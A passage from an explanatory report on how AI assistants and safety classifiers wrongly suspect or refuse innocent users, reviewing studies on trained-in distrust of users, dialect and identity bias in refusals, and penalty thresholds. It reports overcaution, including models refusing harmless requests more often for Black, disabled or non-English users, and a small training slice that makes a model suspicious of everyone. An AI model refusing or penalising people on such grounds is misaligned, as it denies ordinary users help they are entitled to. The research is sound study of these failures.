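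In a follow-up test, Uppaal and colleagues asked each model how it should respond to the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely. Some models, including GPT-5.4, often identified a need for limits that their original answers had lacked. A model's stated view of a request therefore does not reliably predict how it will respond.

A limitation of the matched design is that the prompts have to reveal the user's purpose. Real exploiters have good reason to leave it out, and honest users often leave it out too because they see no need to explain. Many real requests therefore probably resemble the dual-use version, where the models were least reliable. The prompts are also synthetic single messages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. On dual-use requests, its harm ratings were further from the human average than a typical annotator's.

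### One sentence about a grudge

Models appear to assume a good motive when a text leaves the motive open. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, compared how people and models explain a whistleblower's conduct. In one story, Stephan, who works for an insurance company, learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. Depending on the version, he keeps quiet or reports it internally, to the regulator or to a newspaper. In an earlier study, 201 people had explained in their own words why he acted as he did. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of their answers, depending on the version, mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues.

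Wu and Shi gave the story to Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, and had it complete a sentence about what Stephan wanted, 100 times for each version. A malicious motive appeared in 0–1% of the completions. When they added one sentence giving Stephan a grudge against the colleagues, the figure rose to 55–93%. With a control sentence of the same length, about Stephan moving an armchair in his apartment, the figure was 0–7%.

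Other models share Gemma's charitable starting point. In a second story, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never happened. Four recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and five older models from other developers rated the doctor who reported this as less intent on harm than human participants did. The free-text experiment with the grudge used only Gemma.

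A model might privately suspect people and have merely learned to be polite about it. Wu and Shi looked for this in Gemma by training probes to recognise each motive in the model's internal activity. For malicious motives, the probe readings and the model's own ratings did not differ detectably, and a sentence about resentment raised both by similar amounts. The probes could have missed suspicion that doesn't show up along the directions they measure. As far as the probes can show, Gemma's good opinion of the whistleblower was genuine, and a single sentence about resentment could undo it.

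This doesn't show that the model overreacted. A grudge is a relevant fact, and human readers, who never saw the version with the grudge, might have changed their minds just as sharply. The model also may not have estimated a 93% chance of malice, even though 93% of its completions named malice, because each completion may give only the most likely motive.

The person judged is also a third party in a story, and a model may treat its own user differently. If the effect carries over to users, ordinary venting could count against them. Someone who complains bitterly about a former employer and then asks how to get back into an old work account has expressed a grudge that the model could take as a sign of bad intent, even though they may only want their payslips.

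### Training a model to expect exploitation

The grudge changed a model's information about one person, while *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) changed the text a model had seen about AI users in general. The paper defines a "social prior" as a model's expectation about its users' intentions before it interacts with any of them.

The researchers used public reports by OpenAI and Anthropic on how people use AI to compile 1,625 scenarios, each combining a subject area, a type of user and a task, such as a researcher surveying the literature in a field. Another model then wrote sets of four documents in styles such as news articles, research papers and forum threads. The documents in each set shared a scenario and format but differed in the main motive they attributed to AI users. In one version most users wanted to help others, in another they pursued legitimate goals of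 their own, and in a third they just wanted the task done. In the exploitative version most users wanted to gain an advantage through deception, coercion or rule-breaking. For example, the researcher surveying the literature left out contrary evidence to mislead funders.

Kumar and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 12,400 documents for each motive, and repeated the training three times per motive. The copies came to endorse the account of users in their training documents. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users endorsed that account in 98% of its answers, compared with 7% for the original model.

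The researchers tested whether this affected judgments of particular people by having each model label the intent behind every prompt in 300 prompt sets from a larger version of OpenSafeIntent. The labels were positive, neutral or negative. The model trained on exploitative users attributed negative intent to 78% of benign requests and 99% of dual-use ones, compared with at most 2% and 23% for the original model and the other three copies. All the models recognised most of the malicious requests.

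The researchers also gave the models evidence about the individual by placing five earlier requests from the same fictional user before each prompt. These requests were either well-meaning or exploitative. For example, a college instructor had asked for a lesson outline either with examples for students at different levels or with test shortcuts that would give one class an edge over the others. For dual-use requests, an exploitative history instead of a well-meaning one raised the attribution of negative intent by 26 to 29 percentage points in the other three trained copies and by 9 points in the original model, but made no difference in the suspicious model.

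Part of the reason is that a figure of 99% could hardly rise. A well-meaning history could still have lowered it, but it helped the user no more than an exploitative one did. An innocent person therefore could not have convinced this model of their good faith by pointing to a good record.

The suspicion also affected how the model described people who asked for advice. One user had already done a great deal for their husband that year, and asked whether it would be wrong not to go out of their way to help him negotiate a discount on an engine part. The original model described someone who felt unappreciated and wanted balance, while the suspicious model described someone using the task "as a tool for emotional leverage". Across 300 such queries, 36% of the suspicious model's descriptions of users mentioned manipulation, deception, coercion or gaining an advantage over others, compared with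 8% or less for the other models.

### From suspicion to action

The suspicious model helped less with benign requests and more with malicious ones, so its suspicion did not protect potential victims. Each model had to choose one of four responses, which Kumar and colleagues scored 1 for helping directly, 0.6 for helping within limits, 0.3 for asking for clarification and 0 for refusing. The suspicious model averaged 0.79 on benign requests, compared with 0.87 for the original, and 0.27 on malicious requests, compared with 0.03.

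On malicious requests, the model scored 0.24 higher when the user's history was exploitative than when it was well-meaning, while the other models' scores moved by no more than 0.05. It may have learned from the training documents that assistants normally help exploiters. The training also seems to have damaged its conduct more generally, since its score on a short alignment test unrelated to these requests fell from 84 to 23 out of 100. The extra help for malicious users may come from that damage and have little to do with how it classified them.

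The model's negative attributions about innocent users rose from almost none to 78% of benign requests, but the average help score for those requests fell by only 0.08. The model could refuse a request but could not issue a warning, end the conversation or report anyone, so the experiment doesn't show what it would have done to the users it suspected if it had those options.

In a trust game, the model started with $10 and chose how much to send to another player. The amount sent tripled, and the other player could return some of it. Before choosing, the model was sometimes shown a record of ten previous exchanges in which the other player had been either generous or exploitative. In some versions, the model saw the same record, but a random device decided how much came back.

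| Recipient and record | Original model sent | Suspicious model sent |
|---|---|---|
| Person, no record | $1.54 | $3.47 |
| AI user, no record | $0.42 | $3.01 |
| Person, generous record | $6.21 | $7.26 |
| AI user, generous record | $5.99 | $3.66 |
| Person, exploitative record | $3.93 | $0.08 |
| Random device, exploitative record | $3.64 | $7.19 |

When the record showed exploitation, the suspicious model sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to a device. Sending the person almost nothing was reasonable, since little was likely to come back, but the same was true of the device, so the expected loss can't explain the difference. The model seems to have reacted to the idea of a person choosing to exploit it. The original model treated the person and the device about the same.

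The clearest parallel to wrongful suspicion is how the suspicious model treated AI users with a record of generosity. It sent $3.66 to an AI user who had treated earlier partners well, about half of what a person with the same record received when the description did not mention using AI. The group's bad reputation partly offset the individual's good conduct. However, the suspicious model sent strangers with no record more than the original model did, even though it expressed much less trust in people on a questionnaire.

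Kumar and colleagues tested several other explanations. Training on stories of misfortune that was nobody's fault did not make a model suspicious of its users, so gloomy text alone was not responsible. Training on texts about misbehaving AI did not produce the same beliefs about users. A rewritten version of the exploitative training set, which left out most descriptions of how assistants behave, still produced the beliefs and the low trust, though it changed some decisions in the trust game.

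A small amount of exploitative text in training was enough to change the model's beliefs about users. When exploitative documents made up 1% of the training text and ordinary web text made up the rest, the model endorsed the exploitative account 64% of the time, compared with 13% after web text alone. That 1% amounted to about 130 documents, which the model processed roughly three times each. This part of the study measured general beliefs and trust-game choices, so it does not show that 1% would also make a model misread benign requests.

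The results carried over in part to OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The copy trained on exploitative users adopted the belief, and 40% of its descriptions of people seeking advice mentioned manipulation or something similar, compared with 2–7% for the other versions. It sent an unfamiliar person $1.1, while the copy trained on helpful users sent $3.4. When shown an exploitative record, it sent $3.5 to a device and $1.5 to a person, a much smaller gap in the same direction as Qwen's. The copy trained on helpful users sent the device more, $6.5, reversing the order of the two copies in Qwen. The 78% figure for benign requests comes from Qwen alone.

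### What the experiment can show about deployed assistants

These experiments show that general descriptions of users can change how a model judges a particular user, to the point where evidence about that person no longer affects the judgment. The matched sets of documents differed in little besides the motive, so the results are strong evidence that the described motive caused the change. Text that could have a similar effect already exists outside the laboratory. AI companies publish reports on fraud and other misuse of their products, journalists write about them, and later models train on the text.

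The effect may be smaller in a commercial assistant. Qwen3-32B is far smaller than the leading models, and it was trained on the documents last, with no later training to correct their influence. In a commercial model's training, such reports are mixed with vastly more text of other kinds, followed by long training in how to treat users. At Anthropic, that training includes guidance against needlessly assuming bad intent. Real reporting on AI use is also mixed, whereas every document in the exploitative set presented exploitation as the norm. Kumar and colleagues asked five leading models about users' motives, and all five attributed the largest share of AI use to people legitimately pursuing their own goals. This result and the low refusal rates on XSTest suggest that current assistants start with a fairly charitable view of users.

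Even a moderate shift in an assistant's social prior could matter if the assistant had the power to penalise users, because the prior serves as the base rate in the calculation of guilt. With a base rate of 1%, a user who sends a refused request five times has only a 9% chance of being an exploiter. Raising the base rate to 50% raises that chance to 91% for the same behaviour, which is the penalty threshold implied by Blackstone's ratio.

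Training a model to expect the best of everyone would produce the opposite mistake, trusting people who are exploiters. The copy of Qwen trained on helpful users still sent $4.3 to a person with ten exploitative exchanges on record, slightly more than the original model did. An assistant needs to start with an expectation close to the real mix of users and revise it for each individual.

Developers could check their own models for both by using Kumar and colleagues' method of presenting the same request with a good history, a bad history and no history. Adding warnings and account reports to the available responses would show whether a suspicious model goes on to punish. Classifiers and company reviewers would need separate tests, since the experiments on Qwen and OLMo did not involve them.

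## Unequal errors across dialects, cultures and disabilities

A system can wrongly flag innocent people in one group far more often than in another, even if nobody trained it to distrust that group. A small difference between the groups' average suspicion scores is enough, because it produces a large difference in how many people score above a high threshold.

Suppose innocent users' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a company sets its threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. The threshold is then 2.33 standard deviations above the average. (The standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.) Suppose also that innocent speakers of some dialect score half a standard deviation higher on average. The threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above their average, so the system flags 3.4% of them.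 If they score one standard deviation higher, it flags 9.2%.

The system would flag innocent dialect speakers more than three times as often as innocent people in the other group, even though half a standard deviation is a modest difference. If someone picked one innocent person at random from each group, the dialect speaker would have the higher score only 64% of the time.

The table shows what happens under looser and stricter thresholds.

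| Innocent users flagged in the main group | Flagged if scores run half a standard deviation higher | Flagged if scores run one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

A stricter threshold flags fewer innocent people in every group, but it makes the remaining errors more unequal. If dialect speakers score one standard deviation higher on average, innocent dialect speakers are about four times as likely as other innocent users to be flagged under the loosest threshold in the table, and 18 times as likely under the strictest. A company that bans only users with very high scores could therefore issue few wrongful bans and still distribute them very unequally.

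An overall error rate can hide these disparities. If dialect speakers make up a tenth of innocent users and score one standard deviation higher on average, the system flags 1.8% of innocent users overall, which may look acceptable, but about half of the people it wrongly flags are dialect speakers.

*How AI Fails* (2025), which describes a teaching tool about bias in toxicity detection, plots one model's toxicity scores for posts in standard and African American English. The standard English scores cluster near zero, while the African American English scores are spread much more widely. At every threshold except the extremes, the model wrongly labels a larger share of harmless posts as toxic when they are in African American English.

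### Two meanings of equal treatment

Equal treatment could mean equal false-positive rates, so that innocent people in every group are equally likely to be flagged. It could also mean equal wrongful shares, so that the same proportion of flags is wrong in every group. A system usually cannot provide both when one group contains a higher proportion of exploiters.

The conflict follows from the formula for the wrongful share. Writing w for that share and rearranging gives:

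f = d × b/(1 − b) × w/(1 − w)

If two groups have the same detection rate d and the same wrongful share w, the group with the higher base rate b must have the higher false-positive rate f, unless the system never flags an innocent person. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017, in a paper on tools that predict whether offenders will commit further crimes.

Suppose groups A and B have 100,000 users each, and exploiters make up 2% of A and 1% of B. A system that catches 90% of exploiters in both groups flags 1,800 of them in A and 900 in B. If half the flags in each group are wrong, the system also flags 1,800 innocent people in A and 900 in B. That is 1.84% of innocent people in A and 0.91% in B, so an innocent member of A is about twice as likely to be flagged. If the system instead flags 1% of innocent people in each group, the risks are equal, but 35%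 of the flags in A are wrong, compared with 52% in B.

The company could equalise both measures by catching fewer of group A's exploiters, about 45% instead of 90%. Their victims would pay for that.

For penalties, there is a stronger case for equalizing false-positive rates across groups than for equalizing the share of flags that are wrong. An innocent person in group A has no control over how many other members are exploiters, and doubling that person's risk of punishment holds them responsible for other people's conduct. The best argument for equalizing the share of wrong flags is that if flags are right 65% of the time in group A and 48% in group B, a reviewer who gives every flag the same weight will be too hard on group B.

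The conflict arises only if the base rates really differ, and a company's own records are poor evidence that they do. Suppose exploiters make up 1% of both groups and the system catches 90% of them, but it flags 3.4% of innocent people in group A and 1% in group B. If the company records every flag as a violation, its records will show violations by 4.3% of group A and 1.9% of group B. An analyst who trusted those figures would conclude that A's members got more flags because they misbehaved more.

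The mistake grows if the company uses the recorded rates to judge individuals. In the earlier example, exploiters were ten times as likely as innocent users to send a refused request five times. At the true base rate of 1%, someone who does this has a 9% chance of being an exploiter, but the recorded rates make the chance appear to be 31% for a member of A and 16% for a member of B.

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), cited in Wang and Song's *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), argue that unfairness often begins with measurement, when what a system records is a worse proxy for what it is meant to measure in some groups than in others. A flag is a proxy for exploitation, and its accuracy can vary with how people write.

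### Dialect

The evidence below covers only flags and refusals. None of the studies tracked real accounts to see who was warned or banned, so unequal penalties are an inference from that evidence.

Moderation tools systematically flagged African American English as offensive before today's assistants existed, according to studies cited in *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), including work by Sap and colleagues from 2019. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises a subtler pattern that Hofmann and colleagues reported in language models in 2024. The models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt mentioned race, but judged people negatively when only their dialect suggested it. The gap was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which suggests that training had changed what they wrote about race without removing their negative association with the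 dialect.

Kim and colleagues provide the most direct recent measurement. They tested three classifiers that can screen requests to image generators: the open tools NSFW-T and LatentGuard, and OpenAI's moderation service. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,400 harmless image descriptions in each of five dialects of English. The table gives the share of each version that the classifiers wrongly flagged.

| Version of the harmless descriptions | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI's moderation service |
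|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 3.8% | 0.21% |
| African American English | 32.4% | 8.1% | 0.09% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 2.8% | 0.21% |
| Colloquial Singaporean English | 21.3% | 8.6% | 0.25% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 1.3% | 0.17% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 6.5% | 0.17% |

One description was of a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with an open laptop on it. NSFW-T scored the standard version 0.07 and the African American English version 0.69, above its threshold of 0.5.

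The results do not show that classifiers generally flag dialect more often than standard English. NSFW-T flagged Jamaican English about half as often as standard English, and LatentGuard also flagged Indian English less often. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged almost nothing in any version, but it missed most harmful descriptions, catching 30.0% in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

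Kim and colleagues tested whether dialect raises scores merely because it is unfamiliar to the classifier. They added random typing errors to the standard descriptions until, on a numerical measure of meaning, they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did. The errors changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so it was reacting to something specific in the dialects. But the same errors raised LatentGuard's false-positive rate by about 3.1 points, most of the 4.3-point increase for African American English.

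The study's main weakness is that no native speakers wrote or checked the dialect versions. Kim and colleagues had another model translate them back into standard English and found that the meaning and harmfulness had barely changed. But the Chicano English descriptions, which produced the largest gap, were also the furthest from the originals on the measure of meaning. They were only slightly closer to the originals than two unrelated descriptions from the same category are to each other. The 43.8% figure may partly reflect exaggerated or inaccurate rewriting.

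To find the cause, the researchers also trained their own classifier of the same type as NSFW-T. When they trained it only on standard English, its false-positive rates for the dialects differed from its rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 points. When dialect text made up just 1% of the training data, the difference fell to about 0.1 points. The same rewriting process had produced both the training and test descriptions, so real dialect writing would probably be harder to learn. Still, the experiment suggests that the gap comes largely from a lack of dialect text in the training data.

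### Languages other than English

In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) assembled roughly 2,000 prompts for each of ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. A model wrote safe and unsafe requests about situations in particular countries, such as how to register a charity in Goma or impersonate one for money. Native speakers labelled the requests and corrected the software translations.

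Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, whereas the other specialised safety classifiers tended to flag harmless ones. A user writing in Hausa could therefore be blocked too often or protected too little, depending on which classifier a developer had chosen. The leading commercial models made far fewer mistakes of either kind.

A side test gives clearer numbers on harmless material. Azime and colleagues used three commercial models to judge other models' answers, and counted how often a refusal or safety block prevented a judgment. They repeated blocked attempts up to three times to rule out technical faults. With Claude Fable 5, 12 of 350 harmless items in English failed (3.4%), compared with 40 of 370 in African languages (10.8%). None of 823 harmless items failed with either Gemini 3.8 Flash or GPT-5.6 Sol.

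The difference for Fable 5 is too large to dismiss as chance, but its cause is unclear. The counts do not separate blocks by Anthropic's classifiers from refusals by the model. The items also contained other models' answers, which were often garbled in African languages and may have looked suspicious. Fable 5's totals are smaller because the researchers stopped testing it early when so many attempts were failing.

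Poor answers could also indirectly lead a system to suspect ordinary users. Azime and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to score the linguistic quality of models' answers. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 69 out of 100 in African languages and 93 in English, while the small open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 8 and 74. They found many answers that were not refusals but were too broken to help anyone. A user who gets such an answer will probably ask again, and a system may treat the repetition as a sign of misuse. This mechanism is plausible, but the study did not follow users over several messages, so it did not measure how often this happens.

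### A racial gap that shrank

Some differences in error rates between groups come from the test. Wang and Song had four language models, all from Chinese developers, label statements from HateCheck, a published set of examples for testing hate-speech detection. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly labelled 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people as hateful, compared with at most 3.6% for every other group.

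But HateCheck does not contain the same statements about every group, so Wang and Song looked separately at 421 sentence templates that each have seven versions, identical except for the group named. On the 96 harmless templates, GLM's error rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points above its average for the other six groups (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8 points). Most of the original gap came from statements outside these templates. Of the 13 harmless statements about Black people that GLM got wrong, 8 contained reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group use among themselves without hostility. HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups.

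This refutes the simplest reading of the original figures, that the words "Black people" made GLM about three times as likely to condemn a harmless sentence. The remaining gap could be due to chance, because its confidence interval almost reaches zero and the study made 28 such comparisons, across seven groups and four models.

Black users could still face extra risk despite this result. Holding the wording fixed isolates the effect of a group's name, but people in different groups do not all write the same sentences. If Black or gay users are more likely to use reclaimed slurs, a classifier that misreads those slurs will wrongly flag them more often. A wrongful flag is no less harmful to an innocent user because the classifier would have flagged anyone who used the same word. To estimate how unequal the burden is, researchers would need a realistic sample of what each group writes, which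 HateCheck is not meant to provide.

MiniMax M3.1 Flash, another of the models, wrongly labelled as hateful 27 of 173 statements that quoted hate speech to challenge it, with the errors spread evenly across the named groups. Such errors would still affect some users more than others, because some people, including those who receive abuse and want help replying, have to quote it much more often.

Wang and Song's study is also about the people a statement describes, whereas Kim and colleagues varied how the writer wrote. The descriptions of beds and skateboards that NSFW-T flagged did not mention race. Controlling for a group's name in hate speech therefore does not change the dialect results.

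One kind of error persisted under the control, and it shows that unequal errors can leave a group with too little protection as well as too much suspicion. A model called Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about other groups. Its outputs often attributed the missed statements to mere dislike of a particular person.

### Saying who you are

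The student cyber-defenders described earlier were refused more often when they mentioned their role. Haq and Saldías tested whether stating a race or nationality has a similar effect, and whether it matters more than dialect. They used six versions of a prompt to ask two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 fragments of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In three versions, the user first said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other three, the user gave no introduction and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard English.

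Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse after the Black introduction than after the White one, and 1.8 points less likely after the Singaporean one. The introductions differed by only one word, so the comparison is good evidence that the stated identity changed Gemma's behaviour.

Gemma's refusals are weaker evidence of suspicion, because only 38 of the 1,743 that Haq and Saldías counted were outright. The other 1,705 were what they call soft refusals, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt, and 630 of these came after the Black introduction. Users who received a soft refusal lost some time, and had reason to resent it if other people got an answer straight away, but the reply contained no accusation.

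Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect works like a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, because refusals were much rarer in the versions without an introduction. Their counts support this for Singlish, which produced 16 soft refusals, compared with 95 for standard English without an introduction. African American English produced 116, so it had no advantage over standard English. The White and Singaporean introductions account for the remaining 848. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from leaving out the introduction.

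An older study, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024), also varied users' politics and favourite sports teams. It gave GPT-3.5 short user biographies followed by requests that the model refused only some of the time. When the requests were for censored or illegal information, GPT-3.5 refused more often if the biography described a woman, a younger person or an Asian American. It also refused fans of some American football teams, including the Los Angeles Chargers, more often.

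These differences in treatment are not false-positive rates, because a model may be right to refuse someone who asks how to cheat in a test. Chance differences between the biographies may also explain some of the differences in treatment. Li and colleagues compared two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group and found significantly different refusal rates for censored information.

The political results are more relevant to innocent users. GPT-3.5 refused 76% of requests for conservative arguments or policies when the user was liberal, and 44% when the user was conservative. It refused 68% of requests for liberal positions when the user was conservative, and 40% when the user was liberal. Wanting to understand the other side is a good reason to ask for its arguments, and the model made them harder to get for the people most likely to need them.

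The effect of identity varies widely between models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models with 15 personas, asking, for example, whether a Muslim person would classify a text as offensive. The models also rated politeness and judged whether one sentence followed from another, with prompts worded in nine ways. Averaged across models and tasks, the models refused 14.7% of the time for a Black persona, 12.3% for a White one and 4.2% for an able-bodied one. The rates for both Black and White personas were high, so the models were probably reacting mainly to the mention of race.

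The choice of model affected refusal rates more than the persona did. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and the much newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Refusal rates also fell in newer Qwen models, reaching zero in the largest recent version. In Google's Gemma family they rose, from 0.2% for an early 7B model to 13.2% for Gemma 2 9B. Newer models are not automatically fairer, and an audit of one model is weak evidence about another.

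In this study, the model also had to adopt each persona's viewpoint, whereas Li and colleagues' biographies described the user. A model that declines to guess what a Black person would find offensive may be avoiding a stereotype rather than mistrusting a Black user. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues themselves suggest that earlier research overestimated the effects of personas because it tested too few models and tasks.

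### Manners, language skills and religion

None of these studies measured whether assistants misjudge people because their culture has different rules about politeness. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues included a politeness task, but it had the model rate the tone of a text and did not test how models treat a blunt user.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* found that a model's estimates of a user's hostility and bad intent were closely linked, so cultural differences in politeness could plausibly lead a model to misjudge intent. If a model has learned what politeness looks like mainly from American English, a direct instruction that is ordinary in another culture could raise both estimates. People from cultures that prefer indirect requests might have the opposite problem, because a roundabout question about a sensitive subject can look like an attempt to hide its purpose.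 Both effects are still hypotheses, which researchers could test by translating the same harmless request into several levels of directness.

The evidence about limited English is better, though it comes from older models. Haq and Saldías summarise a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who added short user biographies to multiple-choice questions about facts and science. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B withheld answers more often from users with weaker English, less education or a foreign background, and wrote condescendingly to them more often. The questions were ordinary, so these users should have received answers. As in the other experiments with biographies, the users stated these traits outright, and the models might react differently to people whose writing only suggests them.

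On religion, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found an average refusal rate of 8.3% for a Muslim persona and 5.6% for a Christian one, though the model was adopting these personas too. The evidence from religious users is one person's account. A participant in *Beyond the Single Turn*, the study of mental-health support described earlier, used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide and asked it about ritual uses of a prayer. It replied that it could not break curses, which she had not asked it to do, and offered to discuss fiction. She found this insulting and blamed "Western normative frameworks". Her account shows how a refusal can belittle a sincere belief, but one interview cannot show how often this happens or whether it affects members of some religions more than others.

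### Disabled users

A limited literature search found no measured error rate for autistic users or for disabled users in general. None of the studies discussed so far tested anxious users, people who stutter, people with cognitive disabilities or people who rely on speech or communication aids. Two of them include closely related measurements.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues included a physically disabled persona. It was not among the five personas with the most refusals or the five with the fewest, so its average refusal rate must lie between about 5.6% and 8.3%, compared with 4.2% for the able-bodied persona. As with race, this difference may only mean that some models avoid speaking for disabled people.

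Kim and colleagues' test of typing errors is closer to what a real user might experience. Random errors raised LatentGuard's false-positive rate on harmless descriptions from 3.8% to between 6.3% and 8.9%, depending on how heavily the researchers altered the text, but the errors had little effect on the other two classifiers. People with dyslexia or a tremor may make many typing errors, so a classifier like LatentGuard could wrongly flag them more often. But their errors are not random, and nobody in the study had either condition.

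Beyond these figures, there are only plausible mechanisms. An autistic user may keep asking for a literal reason, as in the case of the five repeated requests. Someone with severe anxiety may repeatedly seek reassurance about the same fear, such as whether a cleaning product could have poisoned their child. A person with a cognitive disability may resend a request because they didn't understand a long refusal.

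Speech and communication aids could cause other misunderstandings. When a person stutters, dictation software may turn repeated sounds into repeated words, or treat a long pause as the end of a message and send several fragments. Some people who cannot speak use devices that store ready-made phrases, so their messages may be short and identical from day to day, like those of an automated script.

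Such a misunderstanding could cause large errors. In the earlier example, half of exploiters sent a refused request five times, and doing so raised the probability of guilt from 1% to 9%. Suppose that half of the innocent people in one group of disabled users do the same. The behaviour is then as common among innocent people in that group as among exploiters, so it isn't evidence of guilt and the probability stays at 1%. A company that applied the average figure of 9% to this group would overestimate the probability ninefold.

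The company could correct the estimate only if it knew about the disability. Asking users to disclose a private medical fact to avoid suspicion burdens them, and disclosure might not help. Gemma refused more often when a user said he was Black, and older models refused more often when students explained their role in a cyber-defence contest. The effect of telling a model "I'm autistic" should be tested before anyone assumes it would reduce suspicion.

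The last kind of evidence, users' own reports, is scarce. *Beyond the Single Turn* surveyed 32 users, 13 of whom had met refusals while seeking support, and interviewed six. One of the six had a disability. She said that chatbots helped her save her limited energy for the people in her life, and that she used chatbots more than most people do. A company looking for unusually heavy use might therefore notice her account. She described feeling shame when she read in a refusal that she had raised something inappropriate. She also found it upsetting when a refusal came with advice to take a walk or enjoy nature, because the advice didn't account for her physical limits.

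Her interview also suggests that the same penalty can hurt a disabled user more. She said that without ChatGPT she would not suddenly have a full social life, and that "it would just mean I was more alone and more sad." That loss should raise the certainty required for a penalty. If losing an account hurts someone ten times as much as it hurts a typical user, the company would need to be 99% sure of guilt before banning that person, instead of the 91% that Blackstone's ratio implies.

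## Whether deterrence justifies acting on uncertain evidence

A defender of penalties could accept that these errors happen but argue that people exploit machines that always cooperate, that penalties discourage this, and that the abuse prevented outweighs the harm to innocent users.

### Do people exploit cooperative machines?

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played games for small sums with a partner described as either a person or an AI. In the Trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. The second player then chose between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first got nothing. Among people playing second, 75% chose the equal split when told that a person had trusted them, compared with 34% when told that an AI had.

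Distrust doesn't explain the gap, because second players had expected about as much cooperation from an AI as from a person (83% thought an AI would cooperate, and 79% thought a person would). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players choose at the same time, 49% cooperated with a person and 36% with an AI. In a new game designed to make the partner's cooperation unmistakably kind, 43% returned a person's kindness and 22% returned an AI's. People also reported less guilt about exploiting an AI than about exploiting a person.

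The gap nearly closed in a game where turning on a cooperative partner would have cost the player money. There, 86% cooperated with a person and 80% with an AI, a difference that could be due to chance. People apparently exploited AI for gain and had little interest in beating a machine for its own sake. This supports penalties, since people who exploit for gain should stop when it no longer benefits them. In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, the philosopher Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, drew the broad lesson that people will use a robot for their own ends once they realise it is "cooperative no matter what".

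The games differ from misuse of an assistant, though. Each was played once, with no chance to retaliate, so they show that people are tempted to exploit AI but not whether the threat of retaliation would deter them. Taking points from an AI also hurts no identifiable person, and Karpus and colleagues grant that doing so may often be rational. Someone who tricks an assistant into helping with a fraud has a human victim, and might feel differently about it.

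A later study, *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024), found a smaller difference. In it, 402 people in the United Kingdom played the Prisoner's Dilemma with a series of partners labelled as humans or bots, most with a stated gender. Participants cooperated with humans 52% of the time and with bots 49%, a difference that could be due to chance. They also predicted each partner's choice, so the researchers could distinguish those who defected to exploit an expected cooperator from those who defected because they expected the partner to defect too.

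People exploited humans in about 14% of all choices and bots in about 21%. Exploitation was the motive in 29.5% of defections against humans and 40.6% of defections against bots, so most defections against bots came from distrust. If a machine were known for punishing people by mistake, distrustful users would have another reason to expect bad treatment from it.

The tendency also varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan. The participants cooperated with AI as much as with humans and, unlike the Americans, felt as bad about exploiting an AI as about exploiting a person.

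*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports the experiment that most resembles using an assistant, because it let people talk to the AI. Students played repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-5.2 or with each other. When players could chat before every round, they cooperated with GPT-5.2 at least as much as with another student. So some people exploit cooperative machines in some settings, but the evidence for this is weakest where the two sides can talk.

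### What a penalty must do to deter

There is good evidence that penalties can sustain cooperation among people. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites the classic demonstration, an experiment that the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2000, in which group members could pay to fine one another. But those players could see exactly what each member had contributed, whereas an AI assistant has to infer what its user is doing. False positives hurt the people wrongly punished and also weaken the deterrent.

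Suppose a user would gain g by exploiting the assistant, and everyone the system flags suffers a penalty that costs them S. The system flags exploiters at the detection rate d, so exploiting is worth g − dS on average. Behaving honestly is not free either, because the system flags innocent users at the false-positive rate f, which costs each of them fS on average. Exploiting is the worse choice only if g − dS is less than −fS, which rearranges to:

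g < (d − f) × S

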